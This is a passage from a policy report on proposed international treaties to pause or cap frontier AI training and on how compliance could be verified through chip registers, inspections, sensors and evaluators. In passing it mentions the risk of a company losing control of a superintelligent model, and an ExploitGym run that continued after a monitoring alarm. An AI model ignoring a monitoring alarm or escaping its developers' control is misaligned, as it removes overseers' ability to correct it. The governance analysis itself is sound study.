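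The other countries could in principle offer to pay part of the 30, but they are not in the talks, and the United States does not want the talks to expand. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". A few countries could still bargain for a say. The Netherlands, for example, could offer to keep ASML's machines away from countries outside the deal, but most countries have nothing comparable to offer.

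## Draft treaties that would limit AI training

Most countries are not part of the US-China talks, but researchers have drafted treaties that any state could join. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the fullest draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with the text of each article and the reasons for it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity. They count an AI system as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. Their treaty would stop anyone from building such a system until researchers know how to do so safely, which might take decades.

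### Limits on training, chips and research

Training a model takes an enormous number of simple calculations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit the number of calculations instead. The last column of the table shows how long the calculations would take on 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

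| FLOP used in training | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No permission needed | Up to 7 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors | 7 days to 2 years |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned | More than 2 years |

A developer in the middle band would have to show the inspectors its code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission before it started. Further training of models that existed before the treaty would be capped at a lower level, 10²³ FLOP. Many of those models are already public, but large improvements to them still take a lot of computing.

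These limits are far below what developers now use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the best in August 2025, took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained its 2026 model GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. Even if those chips were no faster than H100s, four months of training would take about 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit. People could keep using Astra, but nobody could train a successor in the same way.

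Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training is dangerous. A limit gives states a definite number to keep to, but most of the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment broke their pledges when the real threshold was highly uncertain. A treaty therefore needs penalties as well as a limit.

The draft would also require any connected group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a facility that its government had declared and inspectors could enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models.

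Finally, members would restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or help people evade the monitoring. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". But they think the treaty would fail without them, because better methods let developers do more with the same chips. They estimate only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. The technical body that runs the treaty could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

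### Members, outsiders and vetoes

Scher and colleagues want every country to join, but they give most of the power to the United States and China. These two countries would at first be the only members of an executive council that would set policy, choose the head of the technical body and pay its regular budget. Both would have to agree to any new measure, and either could veto a decision by the technical body. They could admit others to the council.

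The United States and China need other countries to join a treaty limiting AI training, because someone else could overtake them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. If the United States and China both paused but other countries did not, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Members would therefore deny outsiders AI chips and the equipment to make them. A country that met the ozone treaty's limits could escape its trade bans without signing. The MIRI draft instead reserves supervised chips for members. However, Scher and colleagues hope that Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would accept inspections without formally joining, as it does for nuclear material. If an outsider still tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and eventually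 disrupt the project by other means.

The vetoes could block needed changes to the limits. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten the limits at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both council members approved it. Scher and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third of its previous level each year. If that continued while one country blocked any tightening for two years, a run at the 10²⁴ limit would produce a model that had originally taken 9 × 10²⁴. The danger would therefore grow even though the limit stayed the same. The ozone treaty avoids this problem by letting a two-thirds majority of its parties speed up a phase-out.

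### Chips that cannot train a model

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper proposing a "hardwired" pause of about ten years. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Three of them, the economist Barry Eichengreen, the philosopher Wesley Holliday and Fithian, explained the plan in the Mint article *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*.

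Inference means running a finished model. To train a model, a computer has to run it, measure its errors and adjust its weights repeatedly. Inference-only chips restrict the operations needed for the adjustments, so even a very large number of these chips would be of little use for training. Some could have the weights of one approved model built into their circuits. Chips of this kind already exist, but few companies want them while better models keep appearing, so a pause would make them more attractive.

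The plan also has to deal with the training chips already in data centres, which companies would need for running models until enough inference-only chips were available. Governments would first have to find and register nearly all the existing chips. Fithian thinks tax records would help, because a business that hides $10 million of equipment also gives up the tax deduction for it. Inspectors would check that the registered chips were not training models, using tools that Fithian admits are still in development. Governments would phase out the old chips as production of inference-only chips grew, but could keep some in internationally run "scientific preserves" for research that everyone could see.

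Retiring the old chips would give other countries more time to respond to a breach. Under the MIRI draft, a government with 100,000 H100s in a declared data centre could expel the inspectors and pass the 10²⁴ limit in under three hours. In four months, it could match the rough estimate of Astra's training compute. If the old chips had been retired, it would first have to make new ones. Scher and colleagues think rebuilding could take a decade or more if governments dismantled both the chips and the factories. But the hardwired plan leaves the factories running, so a country that controlled enough of them could return to making the old chips sooner.

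The new inference-only chips would also give suppliers something to sell, as substitutes for CFCs did for DuPont. That makes the plan easier to accept for the companies and countries that would have to enforce it. But the chips may be less profitable if customers no longer have to replace them to keep up with each new model.

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue in Mint that the pause could last because the United States and China would be playing a repeated game, in which cheating brings a gain now and losses later. That depends on how quickly others notice. If a cheat goes unnoticed for k rounds, the condition for cooperation from the repeated prisoner's dilemma becomes

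δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs used earlier, the right-hand side is 0.5. A country that expects to be caught cheating after one round will cooperate if its discount factor, δ, is at least 0.5, but one that expects to stay hidden for four rounds will cooperate only if δ is at least 0.84. If a country can use those four rounds to build a system that lets it dominate the others, there may be no later rounds in which to punish it.

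Both plans depend on the United States and China wanting a pause. So does the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, which, according to Semafor, calls for the two countries to temporarily halt frontier research.

### Starting with principles

A treaty could require much less at first. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, proposes a general agreement with separate protocols for particular problems. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), the Canadian think tank that published the proposal, says it addresses the tasks of spreading AI's benefits around the world, reducing its global risks, and making legitimate decisions about its future.

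Governments used this method to protect the ozone layer. In the Vienna Convention of 1985 they promised to cooperate but set no limits on CFCs. They agreed on limits two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. Countries give up little by joining such a convention, and its regular meetings give them somewhere to negotiate.

A framework convention usually requires little of its members, so states have little reason to stay out. Free riding becomes a problem when negotiators add a protocol that requires real sacrifices, because a country can belong to the convention and refuse the protocol. Nearly every country joined the 1992 climate convention, but the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol that followed it. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem because joining was in countries' own interest, and because it banned some trade with non-members and provided aid to developing countries.

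AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* reports that among the provisions Amodei has suggested for such protocols, he considers a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. Governments that began with the weapons ban could learn to work together, but they might also stop there, and that ban would not prevent a company from losing control of its next model.

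### Treaties that wait for a signal

Each country could also sign on the condition that enough others do. The ozone treaty's condition was based on the number of ratifications and shares of CFC use, and an AI treaty's could be based on computing power. In the sample by Pilz and colleagues, the United States had 75 per cent of AI supercomputing power and China 15 per cent. If a treaty took effect only when its members had 86 per cent, both would have to join, since all countries except China would together have only 85. Neither would have to limit its training before the other did, but either could prevent the treaty from taking effect by refusing to join.

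A treaty could limit AI training only after a model shows dangerous abilities. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal, contains a similar rule for companies. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop certain work, and the other developers would be told and would stop related work too. All of them would resume only after putting safeguards in place.

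Suppose a state would lose 10 units of progress once a treaty's limits applied, and it thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the danger sign would appear. Its expected loss from signing would then be only 2, so more states might sign. After the sign appeared, the loss would be 10 again, and each state would be tempted to let the others limit their training while it carried on. Some might take the danger more seriously by then and accept the loss. The state whose company had found the sign would also have a reason to hide it.

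Scher and colleagues raise another objection to all plans to pause later. By the time a test reveals a dangerous ability, the dangerous model already exists, and inspectors would have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. Companies would also have bought more chips by then. *The Closing Window* (2026) finds that tracking the production of new chips is considerably easier than tracing those already sold. It would therefore be better to register chips from the start and delay only the limits on training until the signal comes. Scher and colleagues similarly propose a gradual version of their treaty that begins with openness and confidence-building.

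The designs discourage free riding in different ways.

| Design | Entry condition | Chips for outsiders | Shared benefits | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | The United States and China lead, others join | Members refuse to supply them | Access to supervised chips and existing AI | Sanctions, then action to disrupt the project |
| Hardwired pause | The United States and China both agree | Factories stop making training chips for anyone | Inference-only chips and research preserves | Loss of supplies and of the other side's restraint |
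| Framework convention | Open to states that accept its principles | Negotiators can decide in a protocol | Wider access to AI is one of its aims | Usually weak until a protocol adds them |
| Conditional treaty | Enough states join, or a danger sign appears | Needs a separate ban | Needs a separate offer | Needs separate rules |

A condition on entry gives an outsider a reason to join only if the others would give up without it. The MIRI draft adds another reason by denying chips to outsiders. The hardwired pause depends less on every member enforcing it, because factories would not make the chips that outsiders might otherwise buy. A country that can make its own chips would escape both measures.

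### Countries that refuse to join

The history of nuclear weapons suggests that some countries will refuse to join a treaty limiting AI training. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* points out that there were five recognised nuclear powers when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect and that four more countries have since acquired the bomb. It argues that the military protection the United States offers its allies has done more than the treaty to keep the number low.

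Scher and colleagues acknowledge the four cases but reply that the treaty probably still kept the number of nuclear states below what it would have been. Stopping most countries from building bombs is useful, but they think superintelligence must not appear even once, so a ban that stopped every country but one could fail completely.

A better reply is that no country can make the best AI chips alone, whereas a country with uranium and competent engineers can eventually make a bomb. Besides ASML's monopoly on the finest chip-printing machines, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes other bottlenecks: the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors and does most of the specialised packaging, and only three companies make the fast memory. The paper concludes that secret factories for frontier AI chips are infeasible today.

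Fithian says China has come closest to building its own supply chain but still depends on foreign parts. He thinks other countries could slow down a superpower that openly refused to pause, though a pause would be much easier with the superpower's agreement. The treaty can therefore withstand a small country's refusal for now, but would fail if China or the United States refused.

The drafts could also draw on the argument about American protection. Scher and colleagues suggest offering members security as well as access to AI infrastructure. A country afraid that a neighbour will use AI against it may want a promise of protection more than cheap chips. But such a promise burdens the country that makes it, and weaker states may doubt that a great power will keep it.

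### Training that needs fewer chips

Even if every country joined, better methods could make the limits obsolete. If the computing needed to train a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, training that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would take 10²² after a little over four years. Someone could then do it in a week on sixteen H100s without needing permission. After ten years, the same training could take one H100 less than five hours. Trends rarely continue unchanged for so long, but progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed about sevenfold.

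This is why they want to restrict research. If restrictions slowed the improvement so that the computing needed fell by only a third each year, the hundredfold reduction would take more than eleven years instead of four. Slowing progress would probably be easier than stopping it, but an inventor could still share a new method in an email, and a company could keep one secret until the treaty ended.

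As AI training needs less computing power, chip factories also become harder to police. *How to Catch a GPU* warns that if inspectors have to control ever smaller training runs, a country can cheat with simpler chips, which a smaller, hidden factory could make. Tracking chipmaking equipment would help.

The hardwired pause has an advantage here, since an inference-only chip remains bad at training even if training takes less computing power. But Eichengreen and his co-authors acknowledge that better algorithms would make it easier to hide a breach with old chips, and that how long the pause could last would depend partly on how fast algorithms improved. Neither plan would work well if someone found a way to build dangerous AI on ordinary computers.

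### What people would give up

A long pause would sacrifice benefits. For example, newer models might speed up medical research, and a delayed treatment would come too late for people who died waiting for it. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up useful abilities, impose costs on industry and end the American lead in AI.

They reply that racing towards superintelligence would be even more dangerous, and that people could go on using existing models. Joel Brookhart, an analyst at the research company SemiAnalysis, told the Los Angeles Times (*Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*, 2026) that a pause in new development would not greatly slow AI companies' growth. But on the Monday after Amodei's September essay, Nvidia's shares fell 3 per cent, Intel's 6 per cent and those of SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, 11 per cent. Those falls do not measure the cost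 of a ten-year halt, because investors may have thought a halt unlikely.

Whether the sacrifice is worthwhile depends mainly on the size of the danger. Someone who accepts Scher and colleagues' illustrative 10 per cent chance of extinction should be willing to wait years for better medicines if the wait would remove much of that risk, while someone who puts the chance at one in a million would have far less reason to wait. The drafts cannot settle this disagreement, but they could shorten the wait for medicines by allowing specialised medical models, as the MIRI draft does.

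The burden of a pause would also be uneven. Companies with approved models could charge high prices for years because nobody could train a competing model. Eichengreen and his co-authors say that regulators would have to stop these companies from exploiting the lack of competition. Countries without a leading AI company would have particular reason to demand a say in those prices before signing a treaty.

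### The power to enforce the rules

An organisation strong enough to stop every dangerous project might itself become dangerous. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most have been useful or mixed, but one could be a black ball, which by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If many people could use such an invention to cause mass destruction, and even a few wanted to, governments would need to prevent nearly every attempt. Bostrom argued that this would require very effective policing within countries and strong governance among them.

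Bostrom illustrated the extreme case with a "High-Tech Panopticon", which he did not offer as an ideal. In the entrepreneur Kristian Ronn's summary, everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officers would watch anyone whose behaviour looked suspicious. Ronn worries that a world government built only to prevent catastrophes could become totalitarian.

The drafts described above would not need freedom tags as long as training a frontier model takes a hundred thousand chips, because inspectors could watch data centres instead of people. If training took fewer chips, they would have to watch more people. Scher and colleagues think monitoring home computers would be morally wrong, and they want to restrict research partly to avoid it. Governments would then interview and track AI researchers instead of monitoring the general public. *Systematically dismantle the AI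 compute* argues that even the chips left over under a treaty would tempt governments to spy on people or to build a dangerous system themselves.

Scher and colleagues answer that a race to superintelligence threatens freedom more than their treaty does. If a company built a superintelligence it could control, they say, perhaps one to ten people would command it. This reply is strong if superintelligence is close, but weaker if it is many decades away, because the treaty's surveillance would start at once and might outlast the reason for it.

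Suppose a treaty would cut the risk of extinction from 10 to 2 per cent. Even if permanent tyranny were as bad as extinction, the treaty would be worthwhile unless it raised the risk of tyranny by 8 percentage points or more. Nobody can calculate these risks with any confidence, but safeguards on the enforcers make the same reduction in extinction risk easier to justify because they lower the risk of tyranny. The MIRI draft bars inspectors from taking data out of a facility and requires consensus for new measures. These rules protect the United States and China from each other, but they give less protection to a small country or a researcher whom both governments want to watch.

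Ronn would rather rely on reputation than on a central enforcer. In his plan, forecasters would bet on how much harm each company was likely to do, and their bets would determine its public score. Anyone who dealt with a low-scoring company would lose points too, so TSMC might refuse to supply a reckless developer for fear of losing its own access to ASML's machines. Pension funds, which he says manage $51 trillion in rich countries, would act first by withholding money from low scorers.

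This form of partner choice also penalises those who keep dealing with the offender, which would reduce second-order free riding. But the funds would need a reason to start, and a fund that earns a lot from AI shares may prefer to leave that to others. A state could also finance its own project. Reputation might therefore improve the behaviour of ordinary companies without stopping the governments and rich developers that a treaty is meant to restrain.

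### Which governments support a limit

As of December 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government supported a treaty limiting AI training, although the MIRI draft and the hardwired pause depend on both governments. Nautilus reports that both have refused to slow AI through regulation. The Los Angeles Times reports that in September, Trump dismissed the risks, said existing laws were enough, and argued that the United States had to keep improving its AI to stay ahead of China.

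Governments have negotiated a binding treaty on AI, but it sets no limit on training. It is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with members across the continent, opened the negotiations in 2022 and finished them about two years later. Countries outside Europe can also join the treaty.

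Holliday told Nautilus that political will may be the hardest part of the hardwired pause, but that it could change within months if cyberattacks began to cripple critical infrastructure. Such a shock may not be enough, because in Tan's model a state that trusts its own precautions more than its rival's may respond to a disaster by speeding up AI development. A shock would be more likely to produce a treaty if the two governments already had a text to sign and a way to verify each other's compliance.

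## Inspection, from nuclear material to AI chips

Governments that agreed to limit AI training would each need to know whether the others were complying. They have faced the same problem with nuclear and biological weapons. International inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to build them, but the treaty that bans biological weapons has no inspectors.

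### Counting nuclear material

Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons have to declare their uranium and plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). At each plant, inspectors compare the records with what they can measure:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 180, it should have 520 left. If inspectors measure only 512, 8 kilograms are unaccounted for, an amount the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. But that is only 1.5 per cent of the stock, so the gap may be a measuring error. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, and seals that show whether anyone has opened a container.

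This accounting covers only what a country has declared. Inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear centre, Tuwaitha, during the 1980s and found the declared material in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered that Iraq had been secretly working to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it must report more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice and take samples that reveal traces of nuclear material. Even so, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence services, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out.

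Inspectors can also detect a violation without being able to stop it. In 1992 IAEA samples suggested that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it admitted. When the agency asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and the IAEA reported the country to the Security Council. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme in 1994, but North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

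### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official custodians, yet it greatly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments doubted this but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

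Negotiators later drafted a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspectors would fail to catch cheats but might expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. Biology is hard to inspect because the same small fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon. AI chips can also do both permitted and forbidden work, but the largest training runs are closer to nuclear programmes in that they need rare equipment and a great deal of electricity.

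### What inspection has to achieve

Inspectors face the same condition as the supplier that had to notice a developer's risky step. If a country gains G by cheating, inspectors detect it with probability q, and the penalty is L, inspection deters the country when

q × L > G.

With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 40, the chance of detection again must exceed 25 per cent. This assumes the cheat keeps its gain after inspectors catch it. If they catch it early enough for other countries to stop the project, it loses the 10 as well, and any chance above 20 per cent is enough.

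The cheat also has to believe that it will be punished if it is caught. If it expects other governments to punish only half the violations that inspectors find, the chance of detection has to exceed 50 per cent. If it expects them to punish only one in five, even certain detection will not deter it. This was the problem with North Korea, which could threaten Seoul with artillery and hope that China would soften any sanctions.

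Quick violations are harder to catch in time. Suppose inspectors visit a data centre once a year, on a day the owner cannot predict, and always recognise a forbidden training run. A four-month run has a 33 per cent chance of coinciding with the visit, which is enough to deter the owner. A three-day run has a less than 1 per cent chance, so inspectors would need to watch the data centre all the time.

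According to Baker and his co-authors, AI inspectors have to confirm four things: that developers report truthfully what they did with their chips, that the reported work follows the rules, that registered data centres do no unreported work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. A cheat will exploit the weakest of these checks. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of violations in registered data centres but only 10 per cent in hidden ones, the cheat will build a hidden one, with an expected loss of 4 against a gain of 10.

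Different methods can back one another up. If six methods each had an independent 30 per cent chance of exposing the same violation, at least one would succeed 88 per cent of the time. In practice, the chances would not be fully independent. For example, a government that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken both interviews and whistleblowing.

Countries also need to show that they are complying without giving away secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that a scheme suitable for road traffic data might be impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula. AI developers worry about secrecy too, since a thief who copied a model's weights could run it without paying for its training.

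Better verification methods can make new agreements possible. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), new ways to verify missiles helped the United States and the Soviet Union agree in 1987 to ban intermediate-range missiles.

### Finding the chips

A chip register would serve the same purpose as nuclear material accounting. Each AI chip would have its own identity number, and inspectors would track it from the factory to the data centre to the scrapyard. They could check a random sample instead of every chip. If an owner had diverted 1 per cent of its chips, a check of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing.

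Inspectors would also have to find the chips already sold. *How to Catch a GPU* cites figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Inspectors could probably trace many of the others, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. The sites in Epoch's catalogue of large data centres hold only 15 per cent of the chips, although Epoch did not look for smaller sites.

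A server could help verify a chip's location by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. An owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but could not make it seem closer without copying the chip's secret key to another machine. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

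Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a test in which a classifier spotted every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, about as much as 10,000 H100s need, but missed all four that used less.

| H100 chips | What the site looks like | Time to pass the MIRI draft's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for so small a building | 27 hours |
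| 1,000 | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 11 days |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Less than 4 months |

The times in the last column assume that the chips run at full speed. At that speed, a site that looks like any other container could exceed a low limit within four months, so satellite images are a poor way to check compliance with such a limit. Intelligence services may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can, but a government trying to hide a data centre could disguise one with 10,000 chips or more.

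Electricity records would help inspectors narrow the search, because data centres use a lot of power day and night. But so do smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, although nobody has systematically tested it on owners who were trying to disguise their activity. Even at 95 per cent accuracy, if 10 of 1,000 sites were secretly training AI, the software would flag 9 or 10 of them and about 50 that were not. Inspectors would have to visit or question every flagged site before anyone imposed a penalty.

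### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they can enter it, count the chips and compare the equipment with the owner's declaration. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors also work alongside staff at AI companies, whom they could question about their work. Video could save inspectors some travel. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a method in which an auditor directs a live video tour of the data centre to confirm that restricted chips are there. The paper is about American export controls, and using such methods to enforce those controls would let governments test them before a treaty depended on them.

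Inspectors cannot tell what a chip is calculating by looking at it. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, which can help, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and an owner might tamper with them. A protected meter built into the chip could keep a reliable count, or stop the chip when it reached a limit. Under some designs, the chip would also stop working unless an authority regularly renewed its licence. Many governments would refuse to let a rival control the licences, so designers have suggested requiring several countries to approve each licensing decision.

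Some chips also have a feature called confidential computing, which keeps code and data hidden even from the computer's owner and can produce a signed record of what the chip ran. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a trial with Anthropic to run safety tests privately. Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand an attack by a determined state. In 2024, Intel reported 55 flaws in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security features. Engineers often cannot repair a flaw in a finished chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

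Devices placed beside the chips avoid some of these problems, because engineers can keep them simple and add them to existing data centres. A network tap would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, and analysts would check whether it matched the work the developer declared. Power sensors could show whether the chips were using more electricity than that work required. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) suggests monitoring, rather than individual chips, the link between a data centre's chips and the outside world.

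Inspectors could also check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The developer would save copies of the model's weights at regular intervals. Inspectors would choose some intervals at random, repeat the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and check whether the result was close to the next saved copy. If 5 per cent of the intervals were false, repeating 60 of them would expose at least one 95 per cent of the time. A developer might fabricate saved copies that pass this check, and researchers do not yet have a complete defence against this. Repeating a declared run also cannot reveal an undeclared one, so inspectors would need to account for the rest of the chips' time.

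Harack and colleagues propose protecting trade secrets by having the two sides build and guard a neutral data centre together. During training, the developer would give the inspectors a cryptographic commitment, a short code calculated from its data. The code does not reveal the data, but any change to the data would produce a different code. The developer would then send the data to the neutral centre. Computers there would check whether the data matched the code and whether the training had obeyed the rules, and only the result would leave the building.

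### People who might talk

Staff may reveal information that technical monitoring misses. Governments could reward whistleblowers and let inspectors meet employees regularly in private, so that an employee who reported something would not stand out. Inspectors could also interview staff separately and look for contradictions in their accounts.

OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of revealing a violation, the chance that at least one would do so would be 94 per cent. If only 20 people knew, the chance would be 18 per cent, below the 25 per cent needed in the earlier example. Companies that use AI to automate their research will need fewer people, so fewer will be able to reveal a violation.

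Biopreparat suggests that these figures are too optimistic for a police state. Tens of thousands of people worked there, but many did not know its purpose, and those who did had good reason to fear the consequences of talking. Whistleblowers are more likely to come forward in countries where they can find a lawyer, a journalist and another job.

### How long the methods would take

Some methods are ready now, while others exist only as designs. The table draws mainly on Ansari, Baker and colleagues, and Harack and colleagues.

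| Method | Present stage | Likely wait |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | In use, but give only a rough picture | None |
| Visits to data centres | Ready | Time to recruit and train inspectors |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Used in other fields | Short |
| Chip registers and location checks | Need engineering work but no basic research | No firm estimate |
| Confidential computing | On some chips, with doubtful security | Available now for limited tests |
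| Taps and sensors beside chips | Designs, with some suitable parts on sale | Several months at best |
| Protected meters inside chips | No working prototype | 18 months to 4 years, then about 4 years to spread |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Early research | No firm estimate |

Harack and colleagues conclude that nobody could reliably verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible. They estimate that devices beside the chips would take several months, which seems optimistic. Baker and colleagues note that precise monitoring might require making and installing millions of devices, one for every chip, and that researchers still have to work out how to interpret the readings.

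The delay matters because controlling chips is easier while so few companies can make them. Ansari warns that the methods a treaty most needs are the least developed, and that other countries may learn to make advanced chips before these methods are ready. But governments can begin the research without a treaty. The research is a single-best-effort public good, since one country could pay for a secure meter and publish the design for everyone. That country would gain only part of the value, which may be why so many of the methods are still only proposals.

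### Evaluators whom the company chooses

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit outside evaluators with access like that of employees. Outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety claims are true (Brundage 2026), and these evaluators could fill that gap. An evaluator inside OpenAI in June 2026 could have questioned the decision to let the ExploitGym run continue after the monitoring alarm. Evaluators can also start work years before engineers finish the new devices.

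However, the companies choose the evaluators, pay some of them and decide what they may see. An evaluator who reports a serious violation may lose the contract to a more agreeable one. A country can object to a particular IAEA inspector, but it cannot choose its inspectors.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its only rival is keeping a promise to slow down. An independent evaluator would report 80 per cent of violations and never accuse an honest company, so a clean report would make the company 83 per cent sure of its rival. An evaluator chosen by the rival might notice just as many violations but report only a quarter of those it noticed. Its clean report would raise the company's confidence to just 56 per cent. In the earlier stag hunt, a company needed to be at least 67 per cent sure of its rival before it would slow down, so only the independent evaluator's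 report would be enough.

A government could choose the evaluators or at least license them. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes proposals in which the state sets safety goals and licensed private organisations compete to certify developers. Competition could make these organisations better at their work, but it also rewards the most lenient ones if developers can choose among them. A public body could prevent this by assigning evaluators and paying them from a levy on all developers.

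A bill in the US Congress would introduce a partial form of inspection. According to the Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, private verifiers would have to monitor the most powerful models and report at least twice a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body. If a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposes making CAISI the main federal institution for frontier AI safety.

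Evaluators who answered to CAISI might satisfy OpenAI's American rivals, but China would have little reason to trust them, since Washington might hide a violation by an American company. The United States would have the same suspicion of inspectors chosen by Beijing. Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI also cannot tell whether the US government has a secret project elsewhere.

To reassure each other, the two countries would need to send their own inspectors or create a body that both controlled. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites, with host-country officials escorting the inspectors. Escorts can keep inspectors out of a room, but it is harder to let inspectors study a training run while preventing them from learning how to copy it. An AI treaty between rivals would therefore depend heavily on the neutral data centre or something like it.

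### Small runs, scattered runs and rules on use

Even good instruments leave a margin of error. If power sensors could measure the work of a 100,000-chip data centre to within 5 per cent, the owner could still hide the work of 5,000 chips, enough to exceed the MIRI draft's limit in just over two days. Two other proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares would ban only training runs a thousand times larger, which would take those 5,000 chips about six years. A high limit is therefore much more practical to enforce by inspection, but it may allow a dangerous model.

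As algorithms improve, a treaty would have to cover smaller and smaller training runs. Developers can also spread a run over many sites. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) using computers on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. Those models were far smaller than the best ones, but the method could improve.

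Harack and colleagues assume the worst on both points and still think that inspectors could verify data-centre rules, provided they also cover small data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* is more pessimistic because it considers how inspectors would find small, undeclared sites. If governments register every chip when it leaves the factory, a small site cannot easily obtain chips without someone noticing they are missing. Chips hidden before the register began would remain a danger until they wore out or became too slow to matter.

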